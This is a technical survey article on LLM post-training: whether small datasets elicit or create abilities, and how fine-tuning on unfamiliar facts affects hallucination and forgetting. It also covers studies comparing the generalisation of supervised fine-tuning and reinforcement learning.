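*LIMO*, short for "Less is More for Reasoning", echoes LIMA in its name and raises the same question of whether a small dataset adds an ability or only brings one out. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* proposes answering it by looking at what the model could do before training. The paper uses "accessible support" to mean everything a model can produce in practice with limited attempts and computing, and it counts training as creating an ability only if it adds to this set.

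The number of attempts greatly affects a model's chance of solving a problem at least once. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 16 | At least one success in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.016% | 1% |

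A model in the second row will look incapable if it gets one attempt, although the solution is within its reach. Training can then produce a dramatic improvement without adding anything new. The paper illustrates this with a common form of RL that rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response y to a prompt x is

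p_new(y | x) = p_base(y | x) × exp[R(x, y)/β] / Z,

where R is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives the right answer 1 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. With β at 0.5, the probability of the right answer rises only to 6.9 per cent. It reaches 60 per cent with β at 0.2, and 99.6 per cent with β at 0.1. A benchmark would register a huge gain, yet the formula has only multiplied the probability of an answer that the model could already give.

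SFT fits the same picture. A perfect SFT run multiplies the probability of each response by

p_demo(y | x) / p_base(y | x),

which is the response's probability in the demonstrations divided by its probability under the base model. If these are 50 per cent and 1 per cent, the factor is 50. If the base probability is zero, the factor is undefined and training can't be a mere change of emphasis. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, so the paper relies on what the model can reach in practice. It distinguishes four situations, to which the table adds an example of each.

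| Before training, the behaviour is | What training has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Already common | Make it more reliable | Answering in a set format |
| Rare, but present in many attempts | Select it and make it common | A solution found once in 100 attempts |
| Behind a series of unlikely steps | Help the model get through the steps | A long proof |
| Out of reach | Supply new information or a better base model | A fact absent from pretraining |

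Which row applies depends on the training text, not on the name of the training method. A stronger model's text can take a student through steps it would almost never have produced itself, so SFT on that text may create an ability. Training GPT-3 with the same loss on its own examples, as in *Self-Instruct*, mostly elicits an ability it already has. For the same reason, the paper objects to comparisons in which SFT uses ordinary demonstrations while RL can also search for good solutions. A fairer test would include SFT on solutions selected by a search or an automatic check.

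The paper's argument is conceptual and it reports no experiments. The survey contains evidence on both sides. The ten corrupted examples support elicitation. Models trained on the shortest correct solutions never learned to backtrack, while models trained with RL did, which also supports elicitation. But the shortest solutions contain no backtracking for a student to copy, so these results mainly confirm that SFT depends on what the demonstrations cover.

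However, several groups found that SFT increased the number of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts. That number should hardly change if training only made existing solutions more common. Yao and colleagues (2026) also found that models trained on chains of thought could combine simple skills to solve problems more complex than those in training.

These findings are compatible if small and large datasets work differently. The small datasets used in s1 and LIMO probably work mostly by eliciting abilities the model already has, because they contain too little mathematics to explain a broad improvement. Hundreds of thousands of solutions from a stronger model can also teach the student methods it rarely or never used before.

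To find out which has happened, researchers would have to sample the base model many times before training and read its reasoning, since a correct final answer can be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 63 per cent chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts. A model that really solves the problem once in every 1,000 attempts, on average, has the same chance.

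## Teaching new facts by fine-tuning

A model can't work out the title of a film in steps, as it can the answer to a mathematics problem, so if the title wasn't in its pretraining data, it can only memorise it or guess. In a talk at Berkeley in 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that SFT on such facts teaches a model to guess. Later experiments have confirmed that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes models less accurate, but researchers disagree about whether Schulman's explanation is right.

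### How correct answers could teach a model to invent

The Decoder reports that one of Schulman's examples is a question asking for the name of the *Star Wars* spin-off film about Han Solo. Suppose a contractor writes the correct answer, *Solo*, as a demonstration. If the film appeared in the pretraining data, the model learns to state information it already has. If it didn't, the model has no basis for the answer, and training pushes it to produce a title anyway. A model that extends this behaviour to other questions will hallucinate, meaning it will present false statements as facts.

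If the contractor has never heard of the film and writes "I don't know", that example trains the model to withhold a title it could have given.

| | Demonstration says "Solo" | Demonstration says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the title | It learns to state what it knows | It learns to withhold what it knows |
| The model doesn't know the title | It learns to state what it doesn't know | It learns to admit ignorance |

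Both harmful cases come from a difference between the demonstrator's knowledge and the model's. Even careful contractors can't avoid them, because they don't know what the model learned in pretraining. The same problem arises when a stronger model writes the demonstrations, and Schulman predicted that models made like Alpaca would hallucinate more often.

Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) sets out the argument at greater length. A model can fit an unfamiliar answer by memorising it, which is harmless but not very useful, or by learning to give plausible answers to questions of that kind. Developers want SFT to generalise, but a model that generalises from such examples learns to make up answers. Goldberg concluded that truthful answers require RL, where invented answers will usually score badly.

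One of Goldberg's readers objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the SFT model made things up less often than GPT-3 or the models trained with RL. But those results cover tasks such as summarising, where the facts should come from the supplied text, while Goldberg's argument is about questions answered from memory. Another reader objected that fine-tuning all the weights also changes what the model knows, so *Solo* becomes one more known fact. This objection is stronger, and answering it takes an experiment.

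### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment on the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short questions based on Wikidata, an online database of facts. They trained the model on twelve kinds of question and kept seven others for a separate test.

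They first measured what the base model knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples of similar questions. With each prompt, they generated one answer by always choosing the most probable next token and 16 more by sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which gave 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

| Category | Base model's answers | Example | Share of questions |
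|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers are ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

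The "unknown" label seems accurate. In the experiments on separate categories, fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2 per cent of the unknown test questions correctly.

The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They trained the model on each set for 50 epochs, by which time it reproduced every training answer. They also recorded its performance at the point when it did best on a separate set of questions, usually after five to ten epochs. Stopping training at that point is called early stopping. No test question appeared in training, so the test measured how well the model could still use what it had learned in pretraining.

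### Slow learning, then forgetting

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, it reproduced most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Test accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and fell further with longer training.

A training set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which alone could explain the lower accuracy. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the unknown facts and trained on the rest. With early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference, so the unknown facts had been harmless up to that point. After 50 epochs, the full set gave clearly worse results than the reduced one, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

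They summarised the relationship with a linear formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K is the number of known facts the model has fitted, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, fitting all of that half should cost 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.15 points. The measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0 per cent with early stopping to 38.8 per cent after 50 epochs, a drop of 4.2 points. The formula gets the level wrong by more than two points in both cases, so it describes the change better than the accuracy itself. On the seven kinds of question that were absent from training, unknown facts also did harm, though the coefficient was smaller (−3.0). Learning where unfamiliar places are can therefore make a model worse at saying who founded a company.

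The damage is easiest to see in models trained on a single category.

| Training facts | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, early stopping | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
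| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, the model got 44 per cent of the highly known questions wrong, all of which the base model had answered correctly with every prompt. Early stopping prevented nearly all of this loss. The best facts to train on were those the model answered correctly only some of the time. Training on them gave 69.9 per cent accuracy on other facts of this kind, compared with 60.1 per cent after training on highly known facts. This suggests that practice helps a model recall facts it can already recall some of the time.

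Fifty epochs is far more than most developers use, and about three times as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT's SFT model. Gekhman and colleagues also warn that early stopping may work less well on a mixture of tasks with different best stopping points.

Their study tested one model, on answers a few words long, without mixing in other tasks. It also counted every wrong answer on a test question as a hallucination. With this scoring, the results show that the model lost access to facts it once knew, whereas Schulman's claim concerns how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer.

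### Forgetting, or a habit of guessing?

Two later studies found the same kind of damage in other models. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a main subject of study. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model about some of these people through further pretraining, so they controlled exactly what it had learned about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four kinds of fact. For one kind, the questions were about people it hadn't been taught about. Accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half for the people it had been taught about, and accuracy on real-world questions fell too. The standard run lasted only three epochs, so the harm can appear without long training.

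The damage depended less on the total number of unknown facts than on whether every fact of a given kind was unknown. For example, replacing a few people's known universities with unknown ones did little harm if some known ones remained in the training set, but even a few unknown universities did severe harm when the researchers removed all the known ones. Removing them also left the model with far less practice at that kind of question, which may account for part of the difference. Dang and colleagues found that training on unknown facts made the model give less weight to the person's name when answering. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of that weight and reduced the errors.

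*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The models were trained on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest model's accuracy on other highly known facts rose to 93 per cent in the first epoch or two, while it was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. With training on known facts alone, accuracy stayed near 96 per cent.

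They doubt that a habit of guessing explains this. If it did, any unknown fact should do about the same harm. They tested this by teaching the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million realistic names, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points, but with identifiers it never fell by more than four.

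They also tried names with one or two parts replaced by identifier fragments. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts, and how similar the base model's internal representations of the new names are to those of real cities.

| New names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
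| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference between facts in the same memory. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan. In simplified form, the change is

Δs = η × a × ρ,

where η is the learning rate, a depends on the answers involved, and ρ is the overlap between the representations of Bergadena and Milan. Once the score of "Greece" passes that of "Italy", the model gets Milan wrong. The researchers use this account only to predict which names will do more harm, not how much harm they will do.

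The experiment is good evidence that interference causes forgetting. It is weaker evidence for Schulman's claim, because the model had already known all the test facts. The test also would not detect a model that had learned to guess only when a question contains a strange identifier. Kang and colleagues (2024) support Schulman more directly. They found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data. Forgetting and guessing may well both occur.

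### The same facts as documents and as chat

If teaching a fact through chat demonstrations does harm because they also teach the assistant how to behave, another format might do less harm. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared two formats in *Teaching Claude Why*, a wider study of how to train Claude's values. They wanted models to learn the contents of Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. They had language models write several collections of documents about it in the style of ordinary pretraining text. Some described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, while others described how Claude tends to behave or what it prefers.

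Kutasov and colleagues then had Claude turn each document into a chat example by writing a question that a lightly rephrased version of the document would answer. They trained separate models on the documents and on the chats. For every collection, the model trained on documents was better at recalling what the constitution contains and at avoiding invented claims about it. On open-ended questions about Claude's values, the models trained on documents did only slightly better. They say this makes sense because those questions test behaviour more than knowledge.

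Their explanation is close to Schulman's. A model learns many true things from documents during pretraining, so it can learn new facts from another document in the same way. Chats mostly teach it how to use what it already knows. A chat example with unfamiliar content may teach the model that the content is true, but may also teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject.

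The facts and names are the same in both formats, so interference alone wouldn't obviously produce this result. This gives some support to the idea that demonstrations teach a habit of guessing. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents work better. The constitution is also an unusual subject, since in the chat examples the model answers questions about itself.

Fine-tuning on questions and answers can still add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues used it to teach Llama-3 about recent news events. But a developer who needs to add many facts would probably do better to continue pretraining on documents or have the model look the facts up.

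### Leaving out what the model doesn't know

If developers want to teach only a way of answering, they can remove unfamiliar facts from the demonstrations. Gekhman and colleagues found that this made long training almost harmless. They also report that Meta's Llama 3 team took care to align its instruction-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining. Long answers are harder to filter because one answer may contain dozens of claims, only some of them unfamiliar.

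Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, developed a way to do it, which they call Recall Rewrite. They applied it to 3,468 demonstrations written by volunteers, to be used for fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model:

1. A stronger language model splits each answer into separate claims and picks out those that require knowledge.
2. It writes five questions about each of these claims, and the base model answers each question twice.
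3. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model rewrites the demonstration without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

The base model knew 79.4 per cent of the claims that required knowledge. Becker and colleagues then had the fine-tuned models write biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against the person's Wikipedia page. The table compares Recall Rewrite with other ways of preparing the same demonstrations. The numbers of unsupported claims are estimates based on the published percentages.

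| Answers in the training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| The base model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 |
| The base model's own answers, after fact-checking | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 |
| Original answers without claims the base model found improbable | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

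Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones, mainly because the model refused to write biographies for half of the people. The biographies it did write averaged about ten supported claims, the same as after training on the original answers, while unsupported claims fell from about 18 to eight. Some of that improvement must come from skipping the more obscure people. Almost all the people or subjects the model refused to write about were ones the ordinary model had got wrong, although in a second test, on a wider range of subjects, it also refused some well-known ones.

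The fourth row is a better test of leaving facts out, because that model hardly ever refused. It made about a third fewer unsupported claims and nearly the same number of supported ones. The second row shows that a model's own answers aren't a safe substitute, since they contain its mistakes.

### Learning new facts with less forgetting

Sometimes the new facts are the purpose of the training. Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting with self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as the teacher. They trained for one epoch on known facts, saved a copy, and continued on known and unknown facts together with the loss

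L = L_SFT + λD,

where D measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the copy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy on known facts then fell by about two points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Penalising changes to the weights themselves worked much less well.

One option tested for developers who don't need the new facts was to train only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. The model still learned the question format and kept 93.1 per cent accuracy on known facts, but it learned only 1 per cent of the unknown ones.

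They also tested both methods on 15,000 of Alpaca's demonstrations, which teach facts only incidentally. A language model judged the quality of the answers.

| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | Answers the judge preferred | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

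The judge's figures come from the fourth epoch and the accuracy figures from the end of training, so they describe different versions of each model. Even so, training on ordinary instruction data made the model lose some of its knowledge, and fairly simple changes to the training prevented this.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also tried changing the answers to the unknown questions, which made up half of the training questions, to "I don't know". They report accuracy only on the questions the model answered, and the table shows their figures converted to shares of all test questions.

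| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Original answers, 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the new answers reduced wrong answers by about 35 points and right ones by about seven. Long training also no longer made the model's answers less accurate. SFT can therefore train a model, with some success, to indicate when it can't answer a question, but someone must first find out which questions it can answer. Finding this out took more than 15 million answers from the base model in this study, so Goldberg's practical objection still has some force.

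Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Most tests count a wrong answer and "I don't know" equally, as zero, so guessing always pays. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that post-training makes the same mistake, and proposes giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error scores −k, a model that is right with probability p gains on average from answering only when

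p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k).

The model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure if k is 1, and when it is more than 75 per cent sure if k is 3. In the experiment above, with early stopping, the model trained to say "I don't know" does better once k exceeds about 0.19.

A score like this can be used directly in RL. Schulman proposed using SFT to teach a model how to express doubt, question a false premise or admit a mistake, and then using RL to teach it when to do so. Goldberg points out that the first step matters because RL can't reinforce "I don't know" in a model that never says it. Both kinds of training can also produce a model that says it too often.

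## A card game: supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Schulman's plan to introduce expressions of doubt with SFT and refine their use with RL assumes that RL can teach something demonstrations can't. Chu, Zhai and colleagues compared the two methods using a card game in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). They trained copies of one model on the game with SFT or RL, then changed a rule. Under the new rule, the model trained with RL did slightly better than the original, while the one trained with SFT did worse. The paper's title became a popular summary of how the methods differ, but later experiments suggest that much of the difference came from the demonstrations.

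### The game and its new rule

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and has to write a formula that equals 24, using each card exactly once. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the main test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. The prompt always states the current rule. Suppose the cards are an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king:

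| Rule in the prompt | A correct formula |
|---|---|
| A king counts as 10 | 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24 |
| A king counts as 13 | (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24 |

A model that has learned to apply the rule in the prompt can find the second formula, but one that has only learned that kings are worth 10 will keep giving the first.

In the other task, V-IRL, the model navigates real streets by following written directions past landmarks, choosing an action at each point. In training it turns by naming a compass direction, such as "northwest", but in the test it has to choose between "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". Both tasks come in a text version and a version with images.

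Chu and colleagues first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on the task with some SFT, then continued with either SFT or RL, using the same amount of computing for each. In SFT, the model copied one expert answer per prompt. In RL, it wrote its own answer, a program checked the answer and returned the result, and the model could try again, up to five times in the card game. The model earned 5 points for a correct formula and lost between 1 and 3 for an error.

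### Scores after the change

Chu and colleagues also tested changes in appearance by switching from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities. For the card game, the table gives the percentage of hands solved. For navigation, it gives the percentage of single steps taken correctly with the new turning words and the percentage of whole routes completed in other cities.

| Task | What changed | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
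|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Values of face cards | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | Values of face cards | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | Words for turning | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | Words for turning | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards, images | Colour of cards | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation, images | City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

In all six tests, RL improved the score and SFT lowered it. This consistency is more convincing than some of the individual results. The test in other cities has only 18 routes, of which the model completed three before either method was applied, 14 after RL and two after SFT. In the text version of the card game, the RL model still failed on 85 per cent of hands. Its gain under the new rule was 6 points with ten attempts per hand, but only half a point with a single attempt.

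SFT did much worse than RL in the card game with images, even under the familiar rules. Chu and colleagues treat this result as an anomaly. They tried ten more runs with different settings, and none got much above 30 per cent. They suspect that the model learned mainly from the many tokens of the formula and too little from the few that name the cards.

The model may still have been able to navigate, even though its navigation score fell from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent. In one failure that the paper prints, the directions were to turn right to face northwest, and the model answered "northwest", which is the correct direction in the old vocabulary.

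Under the new rule, the card-game prompts printed in the paper also give a king two conflicting values, 13 in the task description but still 10 in the instructions for formatting the answer. If the experiment used these prompts, the contradiction may have lowered both methods' scores and encouraged the SFT model to keep using the old rule.

### Why RL needed SFT first

RL failed when Chu and colleagues applied it to the base model without any SFT. When asked for a formula, the base model wrote a long, unstructured answer, such as the beginning of a Python program to search for a solution. The checking program could not find a formula to score, so RL had no successes to reinforce. A little SFT fixed this by teaching the model the answer format. Chu and colleagues note that DeepSeek's RL succeeded without SFT on a different base model, so the need for SFT depends on how well the base model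 already follows instructions.

Too much SFT was also a problem. After SFT had reduced a navigation model's accuracy with the new words to below 1 per cent, RL did not restore it. This makes sense, because the RL also used only the old words, so it did not train the model to use that part of the prompt again.

### The reward hidden in SFT

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; later at ICLR 2026) offers a mathematical reason why SFT might generalise worse than RL. The paper rewrites SFT as a form of RL and looks at what SFT rewards in that form.

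RL changes the model's parameters in the direction that most increases the expected reward. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and R(x, y) the reward for that response. The direction is the policy gradient,

Σ p(y | x) × R(x, y) × ∇log p(y | x),

where the sum runs over all possible responses, and ∇ marks the direction in which the quantity after it grows fastest. SFT moves in the direction ∇log p(y\* | x), where y\* is the demonstrated response. Multiplying and dividing by the model's own probability gives

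∇log p(y\* | x) = Σ p(y | x) × [1(y = y\*) / p(y | x)] × ∇log p(y | x),

where 1(y = y\*) is 1 for the demonstrated response and 0 for all others. This is a policy gradient with the reward

R(x, y) = 1(y = y\*) / p(y | x).

In this view, a response gets no reward unless it matches the demonstration exactly, however good it is. The reward for a match grows as the match becomes less likely: it is 2 if the model would have written the demonstration half the time, and 1,000 if it would have done so once in 1,000 attempts. Wu and colleagues argue that these larger rewards make the model overfit to demonstrations it was unlikely to write.

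Their correction multiplies the loss by the model's probability, which makes the reward 1 for every demonstration. The probability of a whole response is usually tiny, so they apply the correction to each token instead. If pₜ is the probability of the demonstrated token at position t, the new loss is

L = −[p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ],

where training treats the p in front of each logarithm as a fixed number. This takes one changed line of code. They call the method dynamic fine-tuning (DFT).

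Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the raw score of a demonstrated token with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. DFT multiplies this push by p.

| Probability of the token | Push in SFT | Push in DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

SFT pushes hardest on the tokens that the model least expected, while DFT barely pushes on them. The table also shows a weakness in the argument that huge rewards make SFT unstable. A model would rarely sample a response with a huge implied reward, so the two effects cancel and the push on the token's score can't exceed 1. DFT's correction therefore matters mainly because it changes which tokens the model learns from.

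Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 mathematics solutions and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

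DFT did better with every model. On the hardest problems, from the AIME 2024 competition, SFT lowered the larger Qwen model's score from 6.68 to 2.48 per cent, while DFT raised it to 8.56.

Part of DFT's advantage may arise because Wu and colleagues sampled answers from all their models at a temperature of 1. At that temperature, if 60 per cent of the demonstrators continue with one word and 40 per cent with another, the ideal SFT model does the same. DFT in effect maximises the average probability of the demonstrated token instead of its logarithm, so its ideal model always chooses the more common word. Lowering an SFT model's temperature has a similar effect, and it helped the chess models. Wu and colleagues also report that DFT beat SFT in code generation and in mathematics problems with images, but those results don't show whether it would help when a rule changes.

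A token's probability doesn't show why the model assigned it a low probability. Yu and colleagues identify this as a limitation of DFT and describe later methods that also consider how uncertain the model is across all possible next tokens. One of these gives extra weight to improbable tokens where the model was confident in a different token, whereas DFT would nearly ignore them. It is therefore still unclear which improbable tokens a model should learn from.

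### Was the prompt too predictable?

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) keep the loss unchanged and attribute the poor generalization to the demonstrations. In Chu and colleagues' training data, every prompt includes a sentence stating that face cards count as 10. A model can reach a low loss without reading that sentence, so training does little to teach the model to use it. The same thing happened when Kung and Peng trained models on task definitions that the models didn't need.

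To test this, Lin and colleagues trained models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their Sokoban demonstrations always used the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". In one test, the prompt asked for the digits 1 to 4 instead, and the SFT models failed every puzzle. When the researchers kept this prompt but had the scoring program accept only the old words, Llama-3.1-8B solved 90 per cent of the puzzles, almost as many as with the original prompt. This showed that the model could still play but was ignoring the new instructions.

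They then varied the training prompts. For each Sokoban example, they replaced the four direction words with random words and explained the replacements in the prompt. In the card game, they used several values for the face cards. They also tried demonstrations with a chain of thought instead of the answer alone. The table gives the percentage of Sokoban puzzles that Llama-3.1-8B solved.

| Training | Familiar words | Digits | Familiar words, larger grid and two boxes |
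|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed prompt, answers only | 92 | 0 | 8 |
| SFT, varied prompts, answers only | 91 | 91 | 12 |
| SFT, fixed prompt, with reasoning | 99 | 43 | 24 |
| SFT, varied prompts, with reasoning | 99 | 95 | 30 |
| RL after a short SFT | 43 | 28 | 2 |

Varied prompts raised the score with digits from 0 to 91 per cent without any change to the loss, which strongly supports the explanation. The comparison with RL is less informative here, because the RL run went badly even with the familiar words. With Qwen2.5-7B, RL scored 90 per cent with familiar words and 69 per cent with digits, while SFT with varied prompts and reasoning scored 100 and 98 per cent.

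The card game gives a different picture. These are the same Llama model's results:

| Training | Face cards count as 10 | As 5 | As 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards, not four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed rule, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT, varied rules, answers only | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, fixed rule, with reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT, varied rules, with reasoning | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
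| RL after a short SFT | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

The fourth column shows the rule that Chu and colleagues used for testing. Varying the rules in training raised the score on it only from 0 to 6 per cent, whereas demonstrations with reasoning raised it to 86 per cent even with a fixed rule. The test rule uses 11, 12 and 13, which don't occur in training, while counting face cards as 5 uses only numbers the model has practised with. A model that has seen only finished formulas has to produce a new kind of sum in one go, but a model that writes out its reasoning can try combinations. So the predictable prompt explains most of the failure in Sokoban, but only a small part of the failure in the original card test.

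This also helps explain an experiment that led Chu and colleagues to blame SFT itself. They tried more varied demonstrations, which included wrong attempts and the checker's messages, and SFT still did badly under the new rule. But all of these demonstrations used the same rule, so the model still didn't need to read it.

SFT's success in these experiments is partly due to RL. Lin and colleagues took the reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on each game, and kept only its correct answers. They also report the version of each model that did best across the tests, which probably makes every method look somewhat better than it would in practice.

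The length of training can also change whether SFT appears to generalise. When Lin and colleagues trained on answers alone with fixed prompts, scores under changed instructions usually rose briefly and then collapsed. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for training on long chains of thought. Performance on unfamiliar types of task first fell, then recovered to above the base model's level, so a researcher who stopped before the recovery would conclude that SFT generalises badly. The recovery depended on good data and a strong model. Weaker models learned to produce reasoning of similar length but did not learn the procedure.

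### Giving SFT as much data as RL

RL usually trains a model on many attempts at each question, while SFT often uses only one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether this makes the comparison unfair. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve other reasoning tests in subjects such as science and planning. RL raised the average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on the mathematics benchmarks and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the other tests.

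For SFT, they took solutions either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained with RL. With one correct solution per question, SFT on either source roughly matched RL in mathematics but remained behind on the other tests, where the RL-trained model's solutions worked better than the stronger model's.

Hou and colleagues then changed what SFT and RL had in common. During RL, the model had produced eight attempts at each question, some right and some wrong.

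| SFT gets the same | Training examples | What they contain | Other reasoning tests, compared with RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 15,000 | One correct solution to each | Worse |
| Questions that RL solved at least once | About 10,000 | One correct solution to each | Worse, but better than with all questions |
| Number of correct solutions | About 39,000 | As many to each question as RL had found | Slightly worse |
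| Number of attempts | About 138,000 | The correct solutions, plus about 98,000 with wrong answers | Comparable or better |

Matching the questions gives both methods the same problems, but RL learns from many more texts about them. The second criterion removes questions that RL never solved and so could learn little from. The third equalises the number of successes the model can learn from. The last equalises the total number of attempts, and therefore the computing needed to update the model. From a separate check, Hou and colleagues report that extra computing alone doesn't explain the improvement.

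Surprisingly, wrong solutions helped, even though they make up about 71 per cent of the largest dataset and SFT trains the model to copy them as if they were right. Hou and colleagues suggest that many contain correct steps before the mistake. They also had a language model label the methods used in the solutions, such as a way of rearranging an equation, and identified 138 methods. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used rare methods more often in other subjects. That fits the idea that SFT generalises when its examples cover enough methods, but adding data changes other things too.

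SFT did better than RL when about 90 per cent of the 138,000 examples came from the RL-trained model and the rest from Qwen3-14B. A developer following this recipe would have to run RL first to get most of the examples. The result shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, including the benefits outside mathematics, but it does not show that SFT can replace RL.

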